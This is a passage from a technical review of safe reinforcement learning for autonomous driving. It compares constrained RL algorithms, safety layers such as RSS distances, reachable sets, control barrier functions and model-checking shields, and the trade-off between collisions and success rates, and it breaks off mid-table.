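A policy can stay within its collision limit by barely moving the car. In tests by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with a fixed penalty weight of 1 earned high rewards but far exceeded the safety limit. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A weight that adjusts during training should eventually fall if the policy is too cautious, but it may fall slowly. Starting it at 1,000 kept simple simulated robots within the limit but substantially reduced their reward.

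Gradually tightening the budget can help, because the car learns to drive before the penalty becomes large. Designers can also reward progress and penalise a car that runs out of time. In either case, a low collision rate means little unless researchers also report how often the car reached its destination.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, report both measures for five constrained algorithms. They used MetaDrive to replay real traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, with other vehicles that could react to the car. For each dataset, they trained on 5,000 scenarios and tested on another 1,000. Training lasted 3.84 million steps, far fewer than the largest PPO runs without constraints, and used four random seeds.

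The algorithms were CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, a trust-region method with a PID multiplier (TRPO-PID), a method that switches between raising reward and lowering cost (OnCRPO), and PPO with a penalty for exceeding the budget (P3O). Colliding or leaving the road has a cost of 2. The policy controls steering and acceleration directly.

To test whether predicting danger would help, Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained a network to estimate how many steps remain until the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead. After each drive, the program labels the training data by counting back from any violation. The policy receives this estimate along with its usual observations, which gives it information about danger well before a collision. The estimate neither changes the constraint nor blocks any action.

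| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

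Each cell shows the result without the prediction, then with it. On the Waymo data, the prediction lowered the cost and raised the success rate for three of the five algorithms. On nuPlan, it did both only for P3O. It more than doubled the cost for TRPO-PID and OnCRPO there, and also lowered OnCRPO's success rate. CPO became safer but reached its destination less often on both datasets, possibly because the prediction and the trust region together made it too cautious.

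The study's statistical tests compare results across scenarios, not training runs. The significant differences are therefore unlikely to come from the choice of scenarios, but retraining with new seeds could still change which algorithm benefits.

All the learned policies had much higher average costs than the recorded drivers. Replaying the recorded trajectories gave an average cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan, while the best learned policy on each dataset averaged 1.15. PPO-Lagrangian with the prediction averaged 1.54 on Waymo, with a standard deviation of 7.13 between drives, so a few drives with very high costs probably account for much of the total.

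Results often changed sharply when Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained a policy on one dataset and tested it on the other. Without the prediction, TRPO-PID had a cost of 1.15 on Waymo, where it had trained, and 9.70 on nuPlan. Adding the prediction roughly halved PPO-Lagrangian's cost in both directions of transfer, but success fell from 75 to 60 percent in one and from 65 to 49 percent in the other. The cars also covered much less of their routes, so some of the apparent gain in safety probably came from driving less.

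The prediction had a clearer benefit when the researchers added random noise to the simulated distance sensor. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise levels, but stayed below 3 with the prediction.

### A highway framework with a hard check

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares a multiplier method with a system that checks every action. Their system has up to 11 deep Q-networks, which are value-based, and a fixed table of permitted actions. It does not use PPO or a budget for expected cost.

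At each step, a rule checks whether the car is a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and the next one. A table lists which of four actions (speed up, keep the same speed, slow down or change lanes) are allowed for each of the 16 possible results. The main network selects the action it ranks highest. If the table forbids that action, a network trained without it selects another, and this repeats until an action is allowed. If the distances to all four vehicles are unsafe, the car keeps its speed. The reward is proportional to speed while the distances are safe and zero otherwise.

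Yan and colleagues tested the system in CARLA using the exact position and speed of every vehicle. The roads were highways, but the car could not exceed 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour). In the harder versions of each task, neighbouring vehicles sometimes forced their way into the car's lane. The table gives the share of test drives without a collision. "Check only" is an earlier method that uses a single network and takes the highest-valued action that passes a safety check.

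| Task | Multiplier method | Check only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced cut-ins | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced cut-ins | 48.7% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced cut-ins | 64.2% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

The multiplier method did much worse than the full system in every task except ordinary two-lane driving, and it never took the exit in normal traffic. This is weak evidence against PPO-Lagrangian, because the multiplier method used a Q-network and Yan and colleagues had little reason to tune it. They also report that the full system had no collisions while training on two lanes with forced cut-ins, which is hard to reconcile with collisions in 7.1 percent of its test drives.

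In normal traffic, the simple check prevented nearly all collisions without the other ten networks. It failed much more often when other vehicles cut in. Yan and colleagues also tested it with additional rules, one of which applies the checks for both lanes to a vehicle near the lane boundary. With these rules, the share of collision-free drives rose from 38.0 to 87.5 percent on two lanes and from 66.6 to 85.8 percent when exiting, but did not improve when merging.

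## How does a layer recognise an unsafe action?

An intervention layer can only stop the actions that its check labels as unsafe. The simple check in Yan and colleagues' experiments missed many dangers once other cars forced their way in. The quickest checks use the current positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so a car can run them at every time step. Passing such a check does not prove that the car will stay safe. Slower methods based on reachable sets and barrier functions try to prove this.

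### Gap, time to collision and headway

The simplest test requires a minimum gap to the next vehicle. A gap of 20 metres is ample in a car park and short on a motorway, so many systems use the time to collision instead:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

Time to collision fails as a safety measure when two cars travel close together at the same speed. If they are 5 metres apart at 30 metres per second, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. Suppose the leader then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the car behind responds after half a second by braking at 4. They collide about 1.2 seconds after the leader starts to brake. Under Yin and colleagues' 2-second time-to-collision rule alone, a car could pull in 5 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at the same speed.

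Time headway, the gap divided by the car's own speed, covers this case. Here it is 0.17 seconds, a clear warning. But headway does not account for the speed of the vehicle ahead. A gap of 45 metres gives a headway of 1.5 seconds whether the vehicle ahead is matching the car's speed or standing still, and if it is standing still, the car will hit it in 1.5 seconds.

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) uses both headway and time to collision. Each sets a minimum braking level, and the car applies the highest of the two minimums and the policy's own braking. The headway rule requires 20 percent of full braking at 1.6 seconds, 50 percent at 1 second and full braking at 0.5 seconds. The time-to-collision rule starts at 2.5 seconds and reaches full braking at 1 second.

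Kuutti and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm to train a car to follow one other vehicle in a single lane. During training, the car collided 30 times without the safety rules and never with them. They then switched the rules off and tested the finished policies for ten hours. Neither policy crashed, and the smallest headway was 1.69 seconds for the car trained with the rules and 1.53 seconds for the other. A deliberately undersized network crashed in all 120 test drives when trained without the rules and in none when trained with them. The task had no neighbouring lanes and no vehicle behind, so these results cover only the easiest part of motorway driving.

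### The RSS safe distance

A threshold such as 1.6 seconds comes from judgement or tuning. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, derives the distance from explicit assumptions about how hard each car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider the worst case for a car following another in its lane. The leader brakes as hard as the rule assumes possible. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

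d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_own) − v_f² / (2 × b_lead)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_own is its minimum braking afterwards, and b_lead is the leader's maximum braking.

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other, when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 metres while it responds, reaching 31 m/s, and another 31² / 8 = 120.1 metres while it brakes. The leader stops in 30² / 16 = 56.25 metres. The minimum safe gap is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres.

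If the designer assumes that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² and changes nothing else, the car's braking distance falls to 80.1 metres and the safe gap halves to 39 metres.

This parameter can affect whether the car is able to merge. The car needs a safe gap to the vehicle ahead and must leave one for the vehicle behind. If all three vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second and the same assumptions apply to the driver behind, a car 5 metres long needs a space of about 163 metres when its own braking is set to 4 metres per second squared, and 83 metres when it is set to 6. A lane in which every car kept exactly the RSS distance would carry about 1,280 cars an hour at the first setting and 2,450 at the second. In dense traffic, a space of 163 metres may not appear before the car reaches its exit.

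Human drivers often leave less room than even the shorter distance. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to drone recordings of German motorways, with the car's own braking set at 6 m/s². This setting roughly reproduces a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. The recordings contain 99,656 pairs of cars that were closer than RSS allows at some point. A pair counted only if both the lengthwise and the sideways distances were too small, so cars driving normally side by side were excluded.

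In the same recordings, the number of cut-ins classed as dangerous depends heavily on the test. With RSS, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* identifies 4,091 dangerous cut-ins ahead of a car, or 9,364 if cars that cut in behind are included. It compares these with an earlier analysis that found 7,219 using headway and 144 using time to collision. The two works define a cut-in differently, so the exact ratios mean little. But a car that cuts in at the same speed as the car behind it, or faster, has no finite time to collision, which probably explains much of the low time-to-collision count.

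### What the distance assumes

A designer who chooses 6 metres per second squared over 4 assumes that the car's brakes can deliver 6. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, describes own braking as the maximum comfortable rate and gives 4 as an example value. If worn brakes deliver only 4, the 39-metre gap is too short, and in the worst case above, the car hits the stationary leader at about 18 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour.

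*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) explains that braking ability and road grip vary so much that parameters fixed at design time are either unsafe or overly cautious. To address this, *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to adapt the safety margins to the conditions. The margins then depend on whether the model interprets the conditions correctly.

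The leader's braking is also uncertain, because the car behind cannot inspect the leader's brakes. Assuming no upper limit would be safest, but the formula would then treat every leader as stationary and require a gap of 135 metres in the example. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a paper on Mobileye's approach, argues that drivers do not expect the car ahead to brake like a racing car, and that an automated vehicle that expected this would worsen traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

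Even with correct parameters, measuring the distance does not by itself prevent a collision. When the gap becomes too short, the car must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that two cars travelling in the same direction avoid a collision if they carry out this response. The proof does not cover a layer that uses the RSS distance as an alarm but then executes a different manoeuvre.

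### Learning to predict danger

Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, combine a handwritten rule with a learned prediction. The rule accepts an action only if

gap − T_min × closing speed > minimum gap

With T_min at 2 seconds and a minimum gap of 10 metres (invented values), a car closing at 5 metres per second needs a gap of more than 20 metres. At equal speeds it still needs more than 10 metres, so the rule catches short gaps that time to collision alone would miss. If an action fails this test, the layer brakes hard, brakes gently or keeps the present speed, depending on the time to collision.

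The learned part is a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences. Baheri and colleagues first trained a policy without this network, then used recordings of that policy's driving to train the network to predict the next several states. When they trained the final policy, they penalised it heavily whenever a predicted state broke the rule. The prediction therefore changes what the policy learns but does not block the current action.

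Baheri and colleagues tested the policy on a three-lane road with up to six nearby vehicles. It used a value-based algorithm, not PPO. Over 3,000 test runs, the policy with both the handwritten rule and the learned network had fewer collisions than one with the rule alone, though the paper gives the counts only in a bar chart. Both policies had more collisions in denser traffic. The network learns from an older policy's driving, so, like the Atari Blocker, it may fail in situations missing from its training data. Baheri and colleagues propose retraining it regularly.

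More recent systems override the policy when a learned estimate of risk is too high. In *SARAD* (2026), a large language model chooses the manoeuvre, and a smaller one with 0.6 billion parameters estimates the probability that the manoeuvre will end in a collision. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the system switches to fixed rules, such as emergency braking or staying in lane. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains two networks to estimate the discounted probability of future violations and uses the higher estimate, which makes it less likely to underestimate a danger. If that estimate is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over.

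*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop results for a system that hands control to an expert policy during training whenever its own risk estimate rises. Its collision rate was 76.8 percent lower than that of the off-policy algorithm SAC in adversarial training scenarios and 69.9 percent lower in adversarial test scenarios. The similar figures suggest that the benefit carries over to new scenarios. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the risk estimate, because the system also learned from an expert trained on human driving and SAC did not.

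### Testing the policy as well as the traffic

A distance test triggers an intervention at the same gap regardless of what the policy is about to do, so it can intervene unnecessarily when the policy would have braked in time. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates how well the current policy would handle the situation.

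Their safeguard runs every 0.75 seconds:

1. It estimates each nearby driver's style, such as preferred gap and willingness to brake, from recent movements.
2. It simulates up to 12 steps, or 9 seconds, of traffic with the driving policy in control. Each step without a collision earns 5 points, and steps after a collision earn nothing.
3. If the policy scores badly, it tries alternatives, including hard braking, light braking, coasting and partial lane changes.
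4. It intervenes if the best alternative beats the policy by more than 1 point and the gap ahead is shorter than the RSS distance.

This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs most of its simulations on the actions that look most promising. Cao and colleagues tested it with two conventional driving models, one that only follows the car ahead and one that also changes lanes. Neither was a PPO policy. Each version drove 15,000 simulated runs of up to 30 seconds in deliberately aggressive traffic. The arrows show the change from the conventional safeguard to the adaptive one.

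| Driving model | Conventional safeguard | Collisions | Interventions per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following, braking only | RSS distance | 61 → 54 | 92.6 → 58.3 |
| Car-following | Reachable set | 66 → 43 | 96.3 → 51.0 |
| Human-like | Reachable set | 106 → 78 | 167.7 → 80.5 |

Cao and colleagues summarise the results as 20 percent fewer collisions and 50 percent fewer interventions. Collisions fell by 25 percent across the three comparisons combined, while interventions fell by between 37 and 52 percent. Average speed rose by about 5 percent. When reweighted to represent ordinary traffic, the collision rate in the first comparison fell from 8.0 to 4.8 per million kilometres.

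The advantage over RSS is the least certain of these results, since chance could easily produce a difference between 61 and 54 collisions. The published RSS formula is also missing a square in the braking term. This is probably a misprint, but if the code contained the same error, RSS would have been a much weaker baseline. The count of interventions includes hard braking and lane changes but apparently not light braking, which the adaptive safeguard could also use.

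A larger concern is that the safeguard predicts other drivers with the same type of model that controls them in the simulator. It has to estimate the model's settings for each driver, but every simulated driver follows the same rules as the model. Its forecasts would be less accurate with real drivers, whereas the RSS distance doesn't use such forecasts.

### Rules written after each crash

In *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) build up, during PPO training, the rules that identify unsafe actions. The shield starts with no rules. After each collision, training pauses and an expert receives a video and a record of the drive. The expert identifies the mistake and writes a rule against it, and the shield then masks any action that breaks the rule. One rule forbids speeding up if the car could then not avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, assuming that vehicle brakes now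 and the car brakes one step later.

Tests in highway-env covered six tasks, including merging, turning left at a junction and driving on a two-way road. Across five training runs, 28 different expert-written rules were enough to prevent repeated mistakes, with 24 to 26 in each run. The expert wrote most of them in the first 40,000 steps and added about four later, after rarer crashes. A person can write a general rule after one crash, whereas the Atari Blocker needed about 120 examples in Pong.

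Shperberg and colleagues compared PPO with the written rules to plain PPO, PPO with a large collision penalty, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, and PPO with a shield that learns from unsafe actions without an expert. Their plots show that PPO with the written rules soon had almost no collisions and earned more reward than plain PPO. CPO matched PPO with the rules on the ordinary highway, but on the two-way road it converged to a policy that always hit oncoming vehicles. When ten simulated cars shared one set of rules, they had almost ten times fewer collisions in total than ten cars with separate sets.

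The comparison favours the shield because the expert was one of the researchers and none of the other methods received the expert's knowledge. The researchers also did not test PPO with the RSS rules in place from the start, which would have shown how much the crashes added to the existing rules. They describe one avoidable crash that RSS missed, in which two other cars collided at a junction and the impact pushed one of them in front of the ego vehicle. RSS does not predict how a collision changes another car's motion.

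The method cannot guarantee that a mistake will not recur unless the expert's rule covers every version of it. Each new kind of mistake also has to happen once before the method can prevent it, which is acceptable in a simulator. If every available action breaks a rule, the shield picks one at random, though Shperberg and colleagues suggest choosing the action with the least harmful outcome instead.

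### Missed dangers and needless interventions

As with the Atari Blocker, adjusting the threshold trades missed dangers against false alarms. Because dangerous proposals are rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a policy makes a million proposals, of which 100 would cause a collision. A strict threshold catches 99 percent of the dangerous proposals and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the safe ones. A lenient threshold catches 90 percent and wrongly rejects 0.1 percent.

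| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers missed | 1 | 10 |
| Needless interventions | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Collisions if 1 needless intervention in 500 causes one | 21 | 12 |
| Collisions if 1 needless intervention in 10,000 causes one | 2 | 10 |

With the strict threshold, 99 percent of the interventions are needless. These waste time, and if one in 500 causes a crash, the strict threshold leads to more collisions than the lenient one. The two thresholds lead to the same number of collisions when about one needless intervention in 1,000 causes a crash. The right threshold therefore depends on how dangerous the fallback action is as well as on how accurate the test is.

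A better test can reduce both kinds of error. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its shield sharply reduced collisions while often letting the car drive closer to other vehicles. Simply enforcing larger gaps would have increased the minimum distance, so the result suggests that the shield allowed close but safe driving and intervened mainly when a situation was getting worse.

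Learned scores can raise brief false alarms. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) combines a rule with a learned score and compares the result with three measures, including RSS and time to collision. In one near miss, the combined score rose sharply 0.3 seconds into the recording and settled one frame later. Waiting for several high readings in a row would prevent unnecessary braking on such jumps, but it would also delay the layer's reaction to real dangers.

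### When the intervention causes the crash

If the layer brakes hard in response to a false alarm, it can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the car and a vehicle 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 30 metres per second. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the layer brakes at 8, the vehicle behind hits the car, because its driver would need a gap of about 49 metres to avoid a collision. If the layer brakes at 4, the gap shrinks by only 6 metres.

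Shperberg and colleagues' car crashed when it braked in front of vehicles that could not stop in time, which was one of its main types of mistake. Their expert wrote rules against such braking, even though the driver behind might be legally at fault.

A layer can also check the distance to the vehicle behind. Yan and colleagues apply the same safe-distance formula in both directions, treating the ego vehicle as the follower of cars ahead and the leader of cars behind. The layer can then detect when hard braking is risky, but the check doesn't supply a better action.

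Steering can sometimes prevent a crash. In the second of Cao and colleagues' comparisons, the reachable-set safeguard braked hard 687 times and changed lanes about 6 times, while the adaptive safeguard braked hard 28 times, changed lanes about 340 times and had a third fewer collisions. Cao and colleagues explain that the reachable-set safeguard assumed the worst about other vehicles, so it did not make lane changes that might have prevented a crash. Changing lanes requires free space alongside, so a layer still needs a braking fallback for dense traffic.

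A car that brakes earlier can brake more gently. From 30 metres per second, a car stops in 56 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² and in 112 metres at 4 m/s². To use the gentler rate for a stationary obstacle, the layer must start braking 56 metres sooner, which is almost two seconds earlier. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later work on RSS, includes this choice in its definition of the safe distance. The designer specifies how each car will brake over time, and a gap counts as safe if both cars can follow their braking profiles to a stop without touching. A gentler profile for the rear car lengthens the safe distance, so the layer responds earlier.

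A layer that intervenes two seconds earlier also relies on a less certain forecast. The vehicle ahead may turn off or speed up in that time, so the layer will intervene needlessly more often. Intervening earlier is usually still worthwhile if the first response is mild, such as the 20 percent braking that Kuutti and colleagues' headway rule applies first.

The policy can also learn to avoid situations in which the layer has to brake. In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) study a car that turns left across oncoming traffic, with an emergency-braking rule that can override the learned policy. Stopping mid-turn would leave the car in the junction, so they penalise the policy whenever the emergency brake activates. This is so that it learns to approach at a speed that lets the car either pass safely in front of the oncoming vehicle or arrive after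 it has gone.

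## When can a layer prove that the car will not cause a collision?

A layer can prove that the car will not cause a collision only if it shows that an action is safe now and will leave the car with another safe action afterwards, whatever other vehicles do within stated limits. This requires a model of the car and the traffic, and the proof holds only while both behave as the model assumes.

### The proof by induction

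Checking only the next step for a collision is not enough to prove that the car will avoid one. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and makes a decision every half second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. A broken-down lorry is 65 metres ahead. Keeping the same speed for half a second leaves a gap of 55 metres, so the check accepts that action. It accepts the same action at 55, 45, 35, 25 and 15 metres, even though the car can no longer stop in time once the gap has fallen to 35 metres. At 5 metres the check rejects the action and the car brakes fully, but it still hits the lorry at almost 19 metres per second.

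Krasowski and colleagues avoid this through the way they define a verified action. The safety function φ(s, a) equals 1 only if every state s′ that action a can lead to meets two conditions:

- s′ satisfies the safety rules.
- At least one action a′ is verified in s′, so φ(s′, a′) = 1.

In the example, keeping the same speed when the car is 45 metres from the lorry would reduce the gap to 35 metres, where no action is verified. The layer therefore rejects keeping the same speed, and the car brakes and stops 5 metres short of the lorry.

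The proof is by induction. The car starts in a state that has a verified action. When it executes that action, every state it can reach is safe and has a verified action. The same reasoning applies to each later state until the end of the drive, where the last state only has to be safe. The proof does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee also covers an untrained network that picks verified actions at random.

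The definition is recursive, so a program that checks it needs a stopping point. One solution is to compute an invariant set in advance and check that every possible next state lies inside it, as in the pendulum and drone benchmark. Another is to predict the car's motion a few seconds ahead and require the predicted motion to end in a state already known to be safe for all future time.

### Reachable sets with a verified fallback

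A group at the Technical University of Munich used prediction in a layer for motorway lane changes. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, trained PPO to choose between changing left, changing right and continuing in lane. The layer checks these manoeuvres before PPO chooses:

1. A tool called SPOT computes the reachable set of each nearby vehicle, as the area of road it could occupy during each time interval. The vehicle's physical limits and some traffic rules, such as the ban on reversing on a motorway, bound this area.
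2. A planner turns each manoeuvre into possible paths of up to 2.7 seconds and discards those the car could not physically follow.
3. The layer adds full braking to the end of the path. The car never carries out this braking, which serves only to show that it could still stop safely.
4. The manoeuvre passes if the car's area never overlaps with another vehicle's and the path ends in an invariably safe state, one from which the car can remain safe indefinitely.
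5. PPO chooses among the manoeuvres that passed. If none did, a cruise controller with its own safety proof keeps the car in its lane.

The predicted areas grow quickly. Another vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds at constant speed, but only 39 metres if it brakes at 11.5 metres per second squared, the maximum in the study. The self-driving car must avoid the whole stretch of road between those two distances, although the other vehicle will occupy only a small part of it.

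Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, extended the approach to junctions. A car at position s along its lane, travelling at speed v, is in the invariably safe braking set if

s ≤ s_j − Δ_safe(v, j) for every vehicle j ahead, and v ≤ v_max

where s_j is the other vehicle's position, Δ_safe is the safe distance and v_max is the speed limit. In the lane check, every state along the planned path must lie in this set, including the states during the fallback manoeuvre. There are two possible fallbacks. The car can brake to a standstill, or it can accelerate fully until it has left the junction and then brake.

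A second check covers the conflict zones, where the car's lane crosses the lane of another vehicle. The layer treats each zone as occupied from the first moment the other vehicle could reach it. Suppose the car needs 2.5 seconds to clear a junction, and another vehicle is approaching from 30 metres away at 8 metres per second. At constant speed, that vehicle arrives after 3.75 seconds. If it accelerates at 8 metres per second squared up to 14 metres per second, it arrives after 2.3 seconds, so the car has to wait.

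The car normally chooses a new manoeuvre every 0.4 seconds. If no new manoeuvre passes the layer's check, the car carries out the fallback attached to the last one that passed. The layer verified that fallback before the manoeuvre began, so the car does not have to search for a safe action in an emergency.

### Control barrier functions

The CBF-RL method for humanoid robots used a control barrier function h, which is positive while the robot is safe, and limited how much h could fall in one step. In continuous time, the condition is

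ḣ(x, u) ≥ −k × h(x)

where x is the state, u is the control input, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and k is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. It must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore stays there.

For a car following another vehicle, Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, uses a function of the form

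h = gap − (v² − v_lead²) / (2b)

where v and v_lead are the speeds of the car and the leader, and b is the maximum braking of both. This is the gap that would remain if both vehicles braked fully to a stop, ignoring reaction time. If the layer assumes that the leader is braking at b, the condition becomes a limit on the car's acceleration:

u ≤ b × (k × h / v − 1)

With both vehicles at 30 metres per second, b = 8 and k = 1, a car with a gap of 30 metres may keep its speed but not accelerate. When the gap is 15 metres, it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder, so if the policy proposes accelerating, the layer changes the action to braking at 4. When the gap is zero, it must brake at 8. With k = 3, Wang's default inside the safe set, the car may keep its speed until the gap falls to 10 metres. A smaller k therefore makes the layer act earlier and restricts the car more.

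As long as h is not negative, the formula never requires braking harder than b, so the car can always comply. A function such as the gap minus 5 metres doesn't guarantee this, because h can be positive even when the car is closing on a slower vehicle too fast to stop in time. Wang criticises earlier driving work for using constraints that prevent collisions only within the planning horizon.

Wang's layer corrects both steering and acceleration by projection. The constraints cover the vehicles ahead and behind, lane or road edges, the speed limit and tyre grip. If another vehicle cuts in illegally, the constraints may contradict each other. The layer then stops requiring the full safe distance to the vehicle behind, but still forbids hitting it. It also allows more time to restore any safe distance already lost, but keeps that time as short as possible.

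### Shields computed by model checking

In model checking, a program examines every state in a finite model. To build a shield this way, the program first marks all collision states. It then marks any state where all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. During driving, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield is both safe and maximally permissive. It never interferes with a policy that already satisfies the requirement.

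A strict shield blocks every action with any chance of eventually causing a collision, however small, when a safer action exists. In traffic, this may leave the car with few options. Designers can instead permit a small total probability of collision, but this is harder to enforce. A common method compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if the extra risk is too large, but the risks it accepts can add up. If every overtaking manoeuvre adds a 0.1 percent risk and the shield accepts each one, the total risk after 30 manoeuvres is about 3 percent, even if the designer wanted at most 1 percent.

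Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some safe policies. For example, suppose a car reaches junction A or junction B with equal probability, and at either one it can wait without risk or make a turn with a 1 percent risk of collision. The limit for the whole drive is 0.5 percent. A policy that turns at only one of the junctions meets the limit, but a policy that turns at both has a risk of 1 percent. When the car is at A and wants to turn, the shield cannot observe what the car would have done at B, so it must either block some safe policies or permit an unsafe one.

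Their solution lets the shield commit to some of the risky choices. It first allows only the safest actions, then adds choices observed in earlier runs if the worst combination of permitted choices stays within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20 percent limit, this shield allowed 54 percent of the choices of a policy trained only for reward, compared with 21 percent for the classical shield. With a 1 percent limit, both allowed about 21 percent. A car would need a far stricter limit, so it might gain very little from this shield.

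The shield is fast enough for driving, at over 700 checks per second, but the largest model in these tests had about 87,000 states. Seven vehicles, each with 100 possible positions and 100 possible speeds, have 10²⁸ possible joint states. A driving shield would have to use a much smaller model that still includes everything relevant to safety.

### Legal safety

No layer can prevent every collision, because another driver can swerve into the car or hit it from behind while it is stopped. The driving studies above therefore use legal safety as their goal, which counts a collision as a failure only if the car caused it. The proof relies on traffic rules to determine which behaviour by other road users the car must allow for and who is at fault.

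The zero collision rates reported in the two Munich studies by Krasowski and colleagues exclude crashes that other vehicles caused. This makes sense in tests on recorded traffic, where the other vehicles repeat their original movements and cannot brake for the car being tested, so some of the crashes are artefacts. But the exclusion could also hide crashes that happened because the tested car braked sharply in front of another vehicle. Neither study reports how many collisions it excluded.

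Wang goes beyond the traffic rules by requiring the car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind whenever possible. Wang also tested the layer in SUMO, where other vehicles respond to the car, and recorded no collisions there either. The SUMO test is better evidence about rear-end crashes than a replay, although simulated drivers may brake more reliably than people.

### Do these layers make the car too timid?

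All three driving studies compared PPO with and without the layer. In the table, a drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal. The ranges cover two types of neural network on the motorway and three junctions in the city.

| Layer and traffic | Success without layer | Success with layer | Collisions without layer | Collisions with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets, recorded motorway | 95.0–97.1% | 75.4–87.5% | 0.8–1.3% | 0% |
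| Barrier functions, recorded motorway | 83.4% | 93.2% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Barrier functions, SUMO motorway | 88.0% | 68.8% | 0.89% | 0% |
| Braking sets, recorded junctions | 44.4–75.0% | 25.3–29.9% | 1.4–7.2% | 0% |

The cars with a layer also caused no collisions during training. In the recorded motorway traffic, the car reached its goal more often with the layer than without it, but in SUMO its success rate was 19 percentage points lower with the layer. Wang's conclusion that the car reaches its goal as often with the layer as without it therefore holds only for the motorway traffic.

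Most of the loss in SUMO may come from the policy, because Wang trained the policies on recordings and the simulated traffic was unfamiliar. Another version of the policy lost reward in proportion to how much the layer corrected it. That version succeeded in 82.4 percent of SUMO drives with the layer on and 81.8 percent with it off. On the recordings, it succeeded in 88.1 percent of drives with the layer and 90.0 percent without it. The barrier functions therefore had little effect on the success rate of a policy trained to avoid corrections.

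The reachable-set layer had a clearer drawback. When Krasowski and colleagues added it to policies trained without it, the success rate fell from at least 95 percent to about 87 percent. The cars' average speeds were almost the same as those of the recorded drivers, but the cars were more cautious in dense traffic, where the predicted areas of other vehicles left little free road. The recordings probably understate this problem, because the traffic was light and the drivers changed lanes only about once in ten scenarios.

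At the junctions, the car with the full layer failed to reach its goal in at least 70 percent of drives. Krasowski and colleagues tested the two checks separately to find the cause. The table gives the success rate at each junction, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Active checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstrasse |
|---|---|---|---|
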